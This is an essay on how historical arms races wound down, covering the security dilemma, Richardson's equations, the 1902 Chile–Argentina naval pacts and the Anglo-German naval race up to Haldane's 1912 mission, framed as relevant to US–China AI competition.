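# Arms races that wound down: what ended them, and what might apply to AI

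## What an arms race is and what it means for one to end

An arms race is a competitive peacetime build-up in which two states or coalitions arm in response to each other. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons after the Second. Some races ended in war, but others slowed or stopped while the rivals were still at peace. Chile and Argentina settled theirs by agreement in 1902, the leading naval powers limited their fleets at Washington in 1922, and the Soviet–American race wound down at the end of the Cold War. Explanations vary by case. They include a government changing its mind about its rival, a new leader, a shortage of money, the end of a border dispute, and satellites that let each side see what the other was building. What ended these races matters again now that politicians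 and journalists commonly call the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence an arms race.

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) gave a standard definition of an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, which could result from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. This excludes buildups that aren't a response to a rival, as when a government buys weapons to keep its industry busy, to hold down unemployment, or because it thinks it needs a force of a certain size whatever anyone else has. Huntington's example is the US Navy of the 1880s and 1890s, which grew without apparent reference to any other fleet. He also rejected the idea of a "general" arms race among many powers, which he considered either several two-sided rivalries added together or not an arms race at all.

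In an arms race, each side sets its target by looking at the other's forces. Britain did this for its capital ships (battleships and, later, battlecruisers) but not for its cruisers, which it said the Empire needed regardless of what other navies had. Each government must also know roughly what the other has, and its estimate is often wrong. Huntington reports that in 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

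### Fear and ambition

Two governments can race even if both would be content with things as they are. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced this to the security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer often makes another less safe. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet able to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right, but the British often overlooked what every German official knew, that the Royal Navy could threaten Germany's colonies and overseas trade in any quarrel.

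A government that knows its own weapons are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government can take this as proof of aggression and see more weapons as the only sensible answer. Political scientists call an arms race driven by this kind of mutual fear a spiral.

Robert Jervis contrasted this reading with its opposite in a 1976 book, and a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, compares the two. In the spiral model the rival is frightened, so threats make it more hostile and concessions calm it. In the deterrence model the rival is ambitious and takes a concession as a sign that pressure works. It then demands more, and may ignore a later warning even if the other side means it. The same policy can therefore end one race and turn another into a war. According to the handout, concessions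 are most dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, when its demands are illegitimate, when it is strong, and when the concession would help it take more.

The British governments of the 1930s made the mistake the deterrence model warns against when they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. The usual example of the mistake the spiral model warns against is 1914, which is much less clear. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, concluded that historians still cannot be sure whether Britain had read German intentions correctly.

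If historians with access to the archives cannot tell whether a state acted from hope of gain or fear of loss, ministers at the time had little chance of doing so. Jervis (2001) argues in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that either motive can produce the same hostile act, and that if behaviour alone could reveal the motive, states would notice that they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. This difficulty explains the interest in costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile aims would find too expensive or risky to imitate.

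Better information will not end every spiral, though. *Three Types of Spirals*, by the MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera, separates blunders from tragedies. In a blunder, a government wrongly expects threats to make its rival give way, or fails to see that it is itself the threat. Governments can correct these errors of fact. In a tragedy, each side knows that its weapons frighten the other and expects a hostile reply, but sees no other way to be safe, so there is no mistake to correct. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026) takes the most pessimistic view, that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. On that view, the races that stopped are exceptions that need explaining.

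### Races with other engines

All of this assumes that the two sides are reacting to each other. Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, said in 1967 that a nuclear build-up on either side necessarily triggers a reaction on the other. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) argues against this view. It quotes a later Secretary, Harold Brown, who said of Soviet spending, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." It also cites a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that the Soviet Union did respond to American advances in technology, but that the number of its weapons owed more to its defence industry's need for steady orders.

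Trachtenberg and his co-authors are arguing for American nuclear modernisation, and much of their evidence comes from interviews with former American officials, who are not neutral on whether American weapons provoked anyone. The official Pentagon history they quote is harder to dismiss. Ernest May and three other historians and analysts, writing in 1981, found that neither superpower had built its strategic forces only in direct, immediate reaction to the other. They found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and were equally unconvinced by theories of an inexorable Soviet design.

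Domestic politics can drive much of an arms race. Gray (1974), in *The Urge to Compete*, argued that different parties on each side race for many reasons, and recalled a remark by the scientist Jerome Wiesner that each superpower "is running an arms race with itself". If shipyards, generals and ministries keep a race going, reassuring the rival will achieve little, and the change has to come from within the country.

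### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, tried to put the causes of war into mathematics. His model is crude, but it keeps apart several things that the arguments above tend to run together. In the notation of Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, it consists of two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

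dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms are growing. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's arms, so k measures fear. The term −ax is how much the expense and fatigue of its own arms slow that growth, so a measures this burden. The constant g is grievance, a push to arm even if the rival had no weapons. It is negative when a country is content. The letters l, b and h are the second country's equivalents of k, a and g.

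The race settles only if ab > kl. Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms. The first adds k/a units in response before cost stops it. The second then adds l/b units for each of those, or kl/ab units in total. If kl/ab is less than one, each round is smaller than the last and arms level off, but if it is more than one, each round is bigger and arms keep growing.

The arithmetic is easy in the symmetric case, where both countries are alike and each settles at g/(a − k). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

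| Change | Fear (k) | Cost (a) | Grievance (g) | Each side settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Less fear | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Half the grievance | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Heavier cost | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10 | 25 |
| More fear | 1.1 | 1 | 10 | never: growth without limit |

In the starting case, grievance alone would produce only 10 units a side. The other 40 come from each country responding to the other's arms, which is why a fall in fear has such a large effect. The fall need not be mutual. If only the first country's k drops to 0.5, it settles at 25 units and its rival at 30. The rival's own k and grievance are unchanged, but it still cuts its arms by two-fifths because the first country has fewer.

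We can roughly sort the historical explanations by which of these three quantities changed. k falls when a government comes to see its rival as less dangerous, or becomes able to observe what the rival is building. Settling a border dispute lowers g, and a budget crisis raises a. A new leader could change any of the three.

Halving the grievance and raising the cost both bring arms down to 25, so a fall in armaments alone is not enough to identify its cause. But the higher cost gives more protection if fear later jumps to 1.1. With cost (a) at 1.2, the race still settles, at 100, whereas if the countries have only halved their grievance and a is still 1, arms grow without limit. Settling a quarrel lowers the level of arms without making the race any less liable to escalate again. The restraint from cost weakens if economies recover, and if a falls back to 1, arms return to the old level of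 50.

Richardson used the equations to warn that if both countries scrap every weapon but keep their grievances, they will begin to rearm at once, as *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, explains. With the starting numbers, they would head back to 50. Two contented countries, with g and h both negative, can still race if fear outweighs cost and their arms are already high enough. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame as aggression is really defensiveness, which the model represents with k rather than g.

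Richardson tested his equations on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he compared each year's increase with the total, the points fell almost on a straight line. Its slope implied that k exceeded a by about 0.73 a year, well into the runaway range, but he had only four points. Smith adds that pressure from arms industries within each country could produce the same curve without any reaction between countries, and that later studies of military spending offer limited support for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both went nuclear. It is also unclear whether a represents fatigue, bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a country moves towards the force it wants. The equations are much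 more useful for telling causes apart than for measuring them.

Richardson's equations also leave out bargaining and the decision to go to war, two of the most important things that happen in a race. He said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so they don't cover treaty negotiations, in which people do stop to think.

A single number for each side also leaves out new technology. In the naval race between Britain and France, which began in 1841, Britain had far more sailing warships, but that lead mattered less and less as France moved to steam and then to iron. By May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction, and Britain had seven. By one military historian's account, supremacy at sea passed to France, a change that a single number for each navy would not have shown.

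Finally, Richardson's equations leave out decisive advantage, a lead so large that the side behind could no longer resist or recover. In the equations, a country that falls behind arms faster. In Jervis's account of the security dilemma, a state can wait and see if it could survive its rival's cheating, but has to move first if it could not. The American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb was about whether the United States could survive falling behind. Opponents thought it had enough margin to let the Soviet Union gain a lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A modest fall in k would probably do little to reassure people who hold the supporters' view.

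### Three endings

Huntington named three ways an arms race can end: war, an agreement to stop, or victory for one side, which holds the balance it wants until the other gives up. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editor used "petered out" for races that ended without war or arms control. The term is useful because it covers races in which both sides lose interest and neither really wins, as well as those in which one side gives up.

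The ironclad race ended this way. Britain had more industry and was willing to use it, and by 1866 it had nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen, with heavier guns. France gave up any serious effort to change the old ratio of roughly three British ships to two French, though the two countries signed no treaty about it.

Rivals can sign an arms control agreement without trusting each other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that governments often negotiate limits to gain an advantage, by restricting the weapons in which the rival is stronger. Such a treaty may slow a race while each side still thinks the worst of the other.

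A race can also end without ending the rivalry, the lasting hostile relation between two states, and the end of either doesn't guarantee peace. France and Germany enlarged their armies against each other from the mid-1870s to the mid-1890s, when tension eased and the build-up slackened. Germany then turned to its navy and began racing Britain. When the naval race slackened in 1912, Germany went back to racing France on land, and two years later it was at war with both. Huntington, whose list of thirteen races later researchers often reproduced, counted the Anglo-German race as over in 1912. Gray notes the political scientist John Mueller's objection that the race could just as well be extended to 1914, which would mean it ended in war instead of petering out.

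The lull after the ironclad race lasted longer. British and French naval spending hardly changed for almost twenty years, except during a crisis in 1876–77. In 1884 Britain began a new naval race, this time against both France and Russia.

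## Chile and Argentina: the Pactos de Mayo of 1902

Around 1900 Chile and Argentina each had a navy of about 100,000 tons, although neither could build its own battleships. Lacoste's *Chile y Argentina al borde de la guerra (1881-1902)* puts Chile's navy at 33 kg per inhabitant, compared with 26 kg in Britain and 22 kg in Argentina.

The arms race grew out of a dispute over the border in the Andes. A treaty of 1881 put the border along the highest peaks "that divide the waters". The line of highest peaks and the watershed largely coincide north of about 40°S, but further south they diverge, in places by more than 100 km, because some rivers rise east of the main range and cut through it to the Pacific. Argentina claimed the line of peaks and Chile claimed the watershed. Strictly following the peaks would have given Argentina ports on the Pacific, while following the watershed would have put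 some Argentine towns in Chile. In 1893 Argentina renounced any claim to the Pacific coast and Chile any claim to the Atlantic coast, and in 1896 they named the British Crown as arbitrator for whatever their surveyors could not agree on.

That might have been enough if both sides had hurried to arbitration. Luis Cáceres, in *Las relaciones internacionales regionales de Chile hacia 1904* (edited by Garay Vera and Tapia Figueroa, 2021), writes that the Chilean government was convinced Argentina was stalling until its new fleet let it dictate terms. Chile had won the War of the Pacific against Peru and Bolivia (1879–84) largely at sea, and its navy was still well ahead of Argentina's in the early 1890s. Argentina then bought four armoured cruisers from Italy, and by 1898 its navy matched Chile's. In April 1896, Chile's foreign minister, Adolfo Guerrero, already thought that Argentina would never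 beat Chile on the battlefield, but that Chile would go broke first.

| Main armoured ships | Chile | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| In service, 1902 | *Capitán Prat*, *Esmeralda*, *O'Higgins* (about 7,000 to 8,700 tons) | *Garibaldi*, *San Martín*, *Pueyrredón*, *Belgrano* (about 6,900 tons each) |
| On order, 1902 | *Constitución*, *Libertad* (11,800 tons each) | *Rivadavia*, *Moreno* (about 7,750 tons each) |

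In 1899, a meeting of the two presidents in the Strait of Magellan and then an arbitration over the Puna de Atacama, a high desert further north, eased tensions, but incidents in the disputed valleys soon led to more warship purchases. Julio Roca, Argentina's president, said in 1900 that if Chile bought one ship, Argentina would buy two. Historians disagree about who ordered first in the last round. Couyoumdjian, in *Venta de los blindados Constitución y Libertad*, says Argentina ordered its two ships in response to the two Chile ordered in February 1902. Lacoste puts the Argentine order a couple of months before Chile's. His version fits better with the launch of the Argentine ships that October, because ships ordered after February would have had to be built very quickly. Either way, the deliveries would have been staggered, giving Argentina the advantage in a war in 1903 and Chile the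 advantage in 1904. Argentina was already considering two more ships of around 16,000 tons.

Chile's two battleships cost £2.1 million, about 14 shillings for every Chilean, and the government did not have the money. It could borrow only £500,000, less than half the price of one battleship, and at 7% interest, compared with just over 5% on its last London loan, in 1896. Some German banks were willing to lend if their adviser in Valparaíso approved, but he refused because the money would go on weapons and make war more likely. In April 1902 the government asked Congress for permission to spend the fund it held to back its paper currency.

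### The agreements of 28 May 1902

The two countries signed four documents in Santiago, known together as the Pactos de Mayo. *Pactos Chileno-Arjentinos* (1902), a pamphlet by Julio Zegers, a Chilean supporter of the agreements, reprints all four.

In the preliminary act, Argentina declared that it did not interfere in the internal affairs or external disputes of other nations and had no plans to expand its territory. Chile also disclaimed expansion, except for any that resulted from treaties already in force or signed later. This exception was the purpose of the document, because Chile still held land taken from Peru and Bolivia without a final settlement with either, and both hoped Argentina would help them get it back.

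The second document was a general treaty of arbitration. It covered every dispute the two countries could not settle directly, except those that affected either country's constitution. The British government would arbitrate, or the Swiss government if either country broke off relations with Britain. The treaty ran for ten years and renewed automatically unless one side gave notice.

The naval convention was the third. Its main terms were these:

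- Both governments gave up the warships they had under construction and would make no new purchases "for now".
- Within a year they would reduce their existing fleets until they reached a "discreet equivalence", which they left undefined.
- For five years neither would add to its navy without giving the other 18 months' notice. Coastal defences, including submarines, were exempt.
- Neither could sell surplus ships to a country that had an unresolved dispute with the other.

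The third clause removed most of the advantage of restarting first, even though it let either side start building again at any time if it gave notice. The notice period was 18 months, which was also the delivery time in Chile's contracts for its two battleships. A government that received notice could therefore place its own order and have a ship at about the same time as its rival.

In the fourth document, the two governments asked the British arbitrator to send a commission to mark the border on the ground, so that their own surveyors would not argue over where to put each post.

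### What equivalence meant

The convention left open the hardest question, which was how to compare the two fleets. Chile had slightly more tonnage in cruisers and armoured ships already in service, with 42,840 tons to Argentina's 38,990. But five Chilean deputies who opposed the agreements cited official reports that Argentina's fleet had 2.26 times the offensive power of Chile's. Both figures could be right, because much of Chile's tonnage was in older or weaker ships.

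The two governments signed a further act on 10 July, partly to calm critics at home. It allowed each country to reach equivalence by laying up existing ships instead of selling them. Chile would keep the fleet it needed in the Pacific, and Argentina would keep the fleet it needed in the Atlantic and the River Plate. They also agreed that Chile's handling of its existing treaties, meaning those with Peru and Bolivia, was not subject to arbitration.

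Chile and Argentina settled the numbers in Buenos Aires on 9 January 1903. Both would sell the ships they had on order. Until the ships were sold, the British Crown would hold them and could release them only with the consent of both countries. Chile would also disarm the *Capitán Prat*, and Argentina the *Garibaldi* and the *Pueyrredón*, with 18 months' notice required before rearming any of the three. *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)* (Garay, 2012) argues that the Pactos confirmed Argentina's naval superiority. But by the count in the table above, each country kept two large armoured ships in commission, which is close to parity.

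Checking was easy. The ships that mattered were sitting in British and Italian yards, and neither country could have built a replacement in secret.

The race in South America had ended, but all four ships went into other navies. Japan bought the *Rivadavia* and the *Moreno* as it prepared for war with Russia. Argentina's navy minister, Betbeder (1904), told Congress in *Memoria del Ministerio de Marina correspondiente al ejercicio de 1903-1904* that their sale had carried out the treaties. Britain bought the Chilean pair in December 1903, partly out of self-interest. Earlier that year, in February, the trading house Antony Gibbs had begun offering them to Russia, Japan and Germany, and the head of the Admiralty asked it to stop because he feared they would go to someone who could cause Britain trouble.

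### Opposition in both countries

Chile's Senate approved the agreements unanimously. A handful of members in the Chamber of Deputies held them up for 51 days, at one point by proposing to debate the sewers of Santiago instead. The Chamber then passed the arbitration treaty by 59 votes to 7 and the naval convention by 53 to 13.

The five dissidents published a manifesto in August. They argued that Argentina had broken every earlier agreement, that King Edward VII would now decide how large Chile's navy could be, and that a stronger Argentine fleet would threaten Chile in any war with Peru or Bolivia. They described the naval convention with a riddle: I have two, you have four, I may not buy and you may not sell, so how do we become equal? Zegers answered that Argentina was already ahead and that the convention could only reduce its lead. If Chile rejected it and took delivery of its two battleships,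 Argentina would take delivery of its two and then order two more.

In Argentina only one senator spoke against the agreements. The deputies passed them by 62 votes to 5, after debates that Páramo de Isleño's *Un centenario* describes as much rougher. Estanislao Zeballos, a former foreign minister who wanted a larger fleet, campaigned against the agreements in the press. *La Prensa*, the newspaper he had helped to found, complained that Chilean diplomats had drugged their Argentine counterparts into surrendering naval superiority and abandoning the Pacific. Critics in each country were sure that the other had won. The pacts survived because few members of either parliament opposed them, and because former president Bartolomé Mitre and his newspaper *La Nación* backed them in Buenos Aires.

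### Why the race stopped

Debt best explains the timing of the pacts. In March 1902 the Argentine financier Ernesto Tornquist asked Argentina's London bankers, Barings, and Chile's, Rothschilds, to press the British Foreign Office to intervene. The Foreign Office told its envoys in both capitals to propose that the two governments cancel their warship orders. That year the American minister in Buenos Aires reported that both countries were in deficit, could borrow only at high rates, and had already taxed almost everything they could.

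But both countries had been short of money before. According to the Argentine lawyer Jorge Bóveda, the state of the public finances was threatening to end the race by late 1896, yet it went on for more than five years. Chile ordered its two largest ships when it could not borrow to pay for them. Lack of money did not stop either government while it thought the other might keep buying. Neither could easily approach the other without looking weak, but the bankers and the British could approach both at once.

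British mediation was not enough on its own either. Couyoumdjian reports that both governments welcomed the idea of naval limits but would agree to them only if the underlying disputes were settled. For Chile the most important of these were in the north, where it had only a truce with Bolivia and had yet to hold a plebiscite with Peru on whether it would keep the provinces of Tacna and Arica. A promise by Argentina to stay out of these disputes probably mattered more to Chile than two battleships, and Argentina gave up little by making it, since it had already stayed out of the war itself.

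The border settlement cannot explain why Chile and Argentina signed the Pactos, because it came almost six months later. On 20 November 1902, Edward VII issued an award dividing 94,000 square kilometres of disputed land, with 54,000 going to Chile and 40,000 to Argentina. The case had been before the British since 1898, and the worst of the arms race took place while both sides waited for the result. The award removed the main reason to start the race again. Without it, restraint would have depended on a lack of money and might have lasted only until the banks were lending again. Judging whether settled borders usually have this effect requires the statistical research on rivalries.

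There is little evidence that either government came to trust the other. Argentina did not need a new leader to end the race, since the president who had promised two ships for every Chilean one was still in office when his envoy signed the pacts. Chile did have a new president, Germán Riesco, who took office in 1901, but he ordered the two battleships himself before giving them up.

### The claim to be first

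Arms limitation agreements predate the naval convention by at least 85 years, although Lacoste calls it the first in world history. In the Rush–Bagot agreement of April 1817, Britain and the United States limited their navies on the lakes along the Canadian border, where they had fought three years earlier. Each could keep one vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper Great Lakes, none of them over 100 tons or carrying more than one 18-pound gun. They agreed to dismantle the rest and build no others. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice.

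The Pactos seem to have been the first agreement on equal armaments to cover the main seagoing fleets of two modern navies. Lacoste calls them the first modern agreement on equivalence of armaments, but the earlier Rush–Bagot agreement also set equal numbers.

Rush–Bagot is still in force, while the Chilean–Argentine convention barely outlasted its five-year term. Geography partly explains the difference. Only two countries border the Great Lakes, and in 1817 rapids and waterfalls kept other countries' warships out. Chile and Argentina had no such barrier against a third country's navy.

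### Brazil and the dreadnoughts

The Pactos had stopped the Argentine and Chilean fleets from growing but left both larger than Brazil's. In 1904 Brazil set out to catch up with a programme that included three battleships. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose speed and uniform battery of heavy guns made every older battleship look obsolete, and Brazil revised its plans to include ships of the new type. It received two dreadnoughts in 1910, before Argentina or Chile had any.

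Argentina's five-year limit with Chile ran out in 1907, and by Garay's account the Argentine Congress formally renounced the agreement in 1908 so that the country could arm against Brazil. Zeballos, who was foreign minister again, proposed a surprise attack on Brazil to the cabinet. In 1910 Argentina ordered two dreadnoughts from American yards and named them *Rivadavia* and *Moreno*, after the ships it had sold to Japan. Chile ordered two from Britain the same year.

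This could happen without anyone cheating. "Equivalence" tied Argentina's fleet to Chile's, but the fleet Argentina needed now depended on Brazil's. Argentina could not match Brazil without pulling ahead of Chile. Chile could not ignore the new Argentine battleships, even though Argentina had bought them with Brazil in mind, because they could also sail to the Pacific. Huntington thought races among several powers were really sets of two-sided rivalries. This one fits that description badly, because Chile was on good terms with Brazil and was drawn in by Argentina's response to Brazil.

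A naval limit covering Argentina, Brazil and Chile might have worked, and the three came close to discussing one. Chile proposed a treaty with naval limits to Argentina in 1908, but Argentina turned it down because it did not want Brazil included. In 1911 Argentina and Brazil informally agreed to do without a third dreadnought each. Brazil wanted to include Chile, but Argentina refused, saying this would offend Peru. By July 1914 Chile could not finance its second dreadnought because customs revenue and the price of nitrate had fallen. It asked Brazil whether the three countries might keep one dreadnought each, and had received no answer by October. Brazil had already sold its third ship to the Ottoman Empire for lack of money, and the First World War closed the European shipyards to new orders. Chile received its one dreadnought only after the war.

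Chile and Argentina did not come as close to war during this second race as they had in 1898 and 1901. They were buying similar weapons in much larger sizes, but they had settled their mainland border, and Argentina had given up any part in Chile's disputes with Peru and Bolivia. The arbitration treaty did not depend on the naval convention and remained in force after the convention lapsed. In Richardson's terms, their grievance had fallen and stayed low even when fear of new ships pushed their spending back up. The exception was a group of small islands at the mouth of the Beagle Channel, which the 1902 award had not covered. Zeballos began a campaign to claim them for Argentina in 1915, and the two countries nearly went to war over them in 1978.

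## Britain and Germany: the Haldane mission and the slackening of the naval race, 1898–1914

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin as part of an attempt to end the naval race by treaty, as Chile and Argentina had ended theirs. The attempt failed, but the race slackened anyway. By the summer of 1914 the German navy was short of money for new battleships, and the two governments were on better terms than they had been for years, but they went to war that August.

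### Tirpitz's plan

Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office from 1897, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would rather bargain with Germany than fight it. According to the historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), he planned to have two capital ships for every three British ones. That was too few to rule the seas, but enough for a real chance in a defensive battle in the North Sea. Tirpitz expected that Britain, with an empire to guard, would avoid that risk and come to accept Germany as an equal overseas.

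The plan assumed that German industry could keep up the 2:3 ratio. *Strategy and Arms Races* (Echevarria, 2015) calls this reasonable, since Germany's national product doubled between 1889 and 1913 while Britain's grew by two-thirds. But Tirpitz also assumed that Britain would find no naval allies. Britain allied with Japan in 1902, and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Tirpitz also did not allow for the German army, which would one day want the same money.

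Until the German fleet was large enough, it would be in what the Germans called a "danger zone", too small to defend itself but large enough to provoke an attack. In 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior Admiralty minister, said in a speech that the Royal Navy could strike before the other side had read in the newspapers that there was a war. Tirpitz (1920) was still complaining about the speech in *England and the German Fleet*.

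A series of German navy laws fixed the size of the fleet and the age at which each ship had to be replaced, so the programme continued from year to year. This protected Tirpitz from the Reichstag, the parliament. It also made limits harder to negotiate, because the German government could say, as it had told Britain by 1910, that slowing down would require repealing a law.

| Law | What it provided for | Capital ships to begin each year |
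|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 19 battleships | – |
| 1900 | 38 battleships within 17 years | – |
| 1906 | Six more large cruisers, and a switch to dreadnoughts | 3 |
| 1908 | Earlier replacement of old ships | 4 until 1911, then 2 |
| 1912 | Three more battleships and a third active squadron | 2 and 3 in alternate years |

Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that HMS *Dreadnought* wiped out Britain's lead in older battleships. This made it easier for Germany to join the race. In 1907 Britain had ten of the new ships built or under construction, and Germany had five. The German law of 1908 shortened the 25-year service life of older ships so that Germany would replace them with dreadnoughts sooner, though it added no ships to the planned total, as Tirpitz liked to stress.

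Historians disagree about when this became a race. Several historians of the Royal Navy argue that in the early years the Admiralty worried mainly about France, Russia, its budget and new technology, and hardly about Germany. Bönker largely accepts this for the period until after 1906, but thinks German building was a primary concern by 1908. Tirpitz dated the change to 1904, when Edward VII inspected the German ships at Kiel and exchanged "meaningful glances" with the head of the Admiralty. But his memoir defends his own policy, and he had a strong motive to think his fleet had made an impression. Huntington's definition of an arms race requires both sides to be responding to each other, so if the naval historians are right, Germany was building against Britain for most of a decade before there was an arms race.

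### The scare of 1909

In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), told the House of Commons that Germany was building ahead of schedule. It had ordered four battleships from the 1909 programme the previous autumn and had already laid down one of them. The Spectator (1909) wrote that Germany might therefore have 17 dreadnoughts ready in April 1912 instead of 13. Conservatives took up the slogan "We want eight". The Liberal cabinet, which had been arguing over whether to build four ships or six, eventually ordered eight.

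The 17 German ships never appeared. Germany had placed some contracts early but was not finishing ships any faster. The British could not be sure of this at the time, because they could easily see hulls on slipways but not orders for guns and armour, which took longest to make. Chile and Argentina had avoided this problem by buying their battleships abroad.

David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, introduced new taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909 to pay for the ships and old-age pensions. The House of Lords rejected the budget, which set off a constitutional crisis, but it became law the next year. Britain could afford both the ships and the pensions. Its tax revenue rose from £130 million in 1905–06 to £171 million in 1914–15, enough for another £18 million a year for the navy and £22 million for social reform, while it also paid off about £10 million of debt a year.

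Germany also had to pay for its warships in 1909 and could not agree on whom to tax. The government proposed an inheritance tax, which landowners hated, and the Reichstag rejected it. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, lost his job soon afterwards. Skold (2023), in *The Race with No Finish Line*, writes that August Bebel, the leader of the German Social Democrats, privately urged the British to keep building warships because he feared that any sign of weakness would encourage the Kaiser.

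Bönker thinks Britain had won the race almost as soon as it started. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26. Echevarria, who counts only ships in service, gives 29 and 17. By either count, Britain had over 70% more.

### How Haldane came to Berlin

The new German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spent two years seeking an agreement with Britain. He offered to slow German naval shipbuilding if Britain would promise to stay neutral in a European war. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, thought this would give Britain very little. Then, in July 1911, Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco to put pressure on France, and Britain publicly backed the French. Tirpitz told Bethmann Hollweg that Germany had suffered a diplomatic defeat and should answer it with a new navy bill.

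Two businessmen tried to prevent this: Albert Ballin, who ran the Hamburg-America shipping line and knew the Kaiser well, and Sir Ernest Cassel, a German-born banker in London. It is unclear who made the first move. The historian John Röhl's biography of the Kaiser (Cambridge University Press) credits Ballin and Cassel with the initiative. The International Churchill Society (2015) says Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who had taken over the Admiralty in October 1911, proposed Cassel's trip. In January 1912 Cassel took a memorandum from members of the cabinet to Berlin and brought back a friendly reply in which the Kaiser asked for direct talks.

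This suited both governments, because each could think that the other had asked for talks. Haldane understood that he was answering a message from the Kaiser. According to Röhl, the Kaiser thought that the British had changed their minds purely out of fear, which gave him little reason to stop the naval buildup that had frightened them.

Haldane arrived on 8 February. The Spectator (1912) reported that his visit was understood to concern education but guessed that he would also talk politics. He was to find out whether an agreement was possible, but had no power to make one. The timing was bad. The day before he arrived, the Kaiser had told the Reichstag that new army and navy bills were on the way. The day after, Churchill said in a speech in Glasgow that the navy was a necessity to Britain but "more in the nature of a luxury" to Germany. German newspapers repeated the word "luxury" for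 weeks.

On 9 February Haldane spent nearly three hours with the Kaiser and Tirpitz. He told them that Britain would lay down two ships for every one Germany added to its programme. Tirpitz wanted Britain to limit its own building, and objected to its traditional "two-power standard", a navy as strong as the next two combined. Since they could not agree on a ratio, they considered leaving ships out of the agreement. Under this plan, the two governments would first settle their political differences. The Kaiser would then announce that he no longer needed the bill in its original form and would spread the new ships over a longer period.

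The Kaiser also gave Haldane a confidential copy of the draft bill. Haldane saw that it was long and complicated, and put it in his pocket without reading it. The Admiralty studied it in London and found that the three extra battleships were the smaller part of the planned increase. The bill also provided for about 15,000 more men and a third active squadron. It would keep about four-fifths of the German fleet, including 25 battleships and 8 battlecruisers, ready for war at all times.

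Tirpitz said that he was only correcting a weakness. The German navy relied on conscripts, and the arrival of new ones each autumn left it unfit to fight for part of the year. The British saw a fleet that would now be ready all year and could attack without warning from a few hundred miles away. Both were describing the same change and both could have been sincere, which makes this a clear example of the security dilemma.

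### Neutrality for ships

On 10 February Bethmann Hollweg gave Haldane a draft agreement. Each country would promise not to join any combination directed against the other. If either became "entangled in a war with one or more other powers", the other would observe at least "a benevolent neutrality" and try to keep the war from spreading. This duty would not apply where it conflicted with existing agreements, but neither country could make new agreements that conflicted with it.

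The exception for existing agreements helped only Germany, though it looked fair. Germany had a written alliance with Austria-Hungary, so it could still go to war alongside its ally. Britain had only an informal understanding with France, so it would have had to stand aside if Germany attacked France and seized Dunkirk, Calais and Boulogne. Haldane told Bethmann Hollweg that he saw no prospect of Britain accepting this. He suggested instead that each country promise not to attack the other without provocation, and not to join anyone else in doing so.

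Grey turned this into the British offer and gave it to the German ambassador, Count Metternich, in March. In the offer, England promised that it "will neither make nor join in any unprovoked attack upon Germany". It also declared that no treaty or combination it belonged to had such an attack as its object, and that it would not join one that did. Germany would promise the same in return. Grey refused to use the word "neutrality" because people would read more into it than he meant.

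*Britain and Germany*, a newspaper report of July 1915, summarises the same exchange from a semi-official German account. The German government thought Grey was offering only what civilised countries already owed one another. It replied with a promise of neutrality that would apply only if the country at war "cannot be said" to be the aggressor. This was a real concession, since the first draft had covered any war, whoever started it. But someone would still have had to decide who the aggressor was, and in August 1914 every continental power claimed to be defending itself.

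According to Metternich's instructions, the chancellor could recommend giving up the essential parts of the navy bill only in return for a British guarantee of neutrality "of a far-reaching character". Britain could not agree, because having fewer German battleships to face in the meantime would not make up for the danger of staying out of a European war. Germany might well defeat France and control the Channel coast, and would then be free to spend as much as it liked on ships.

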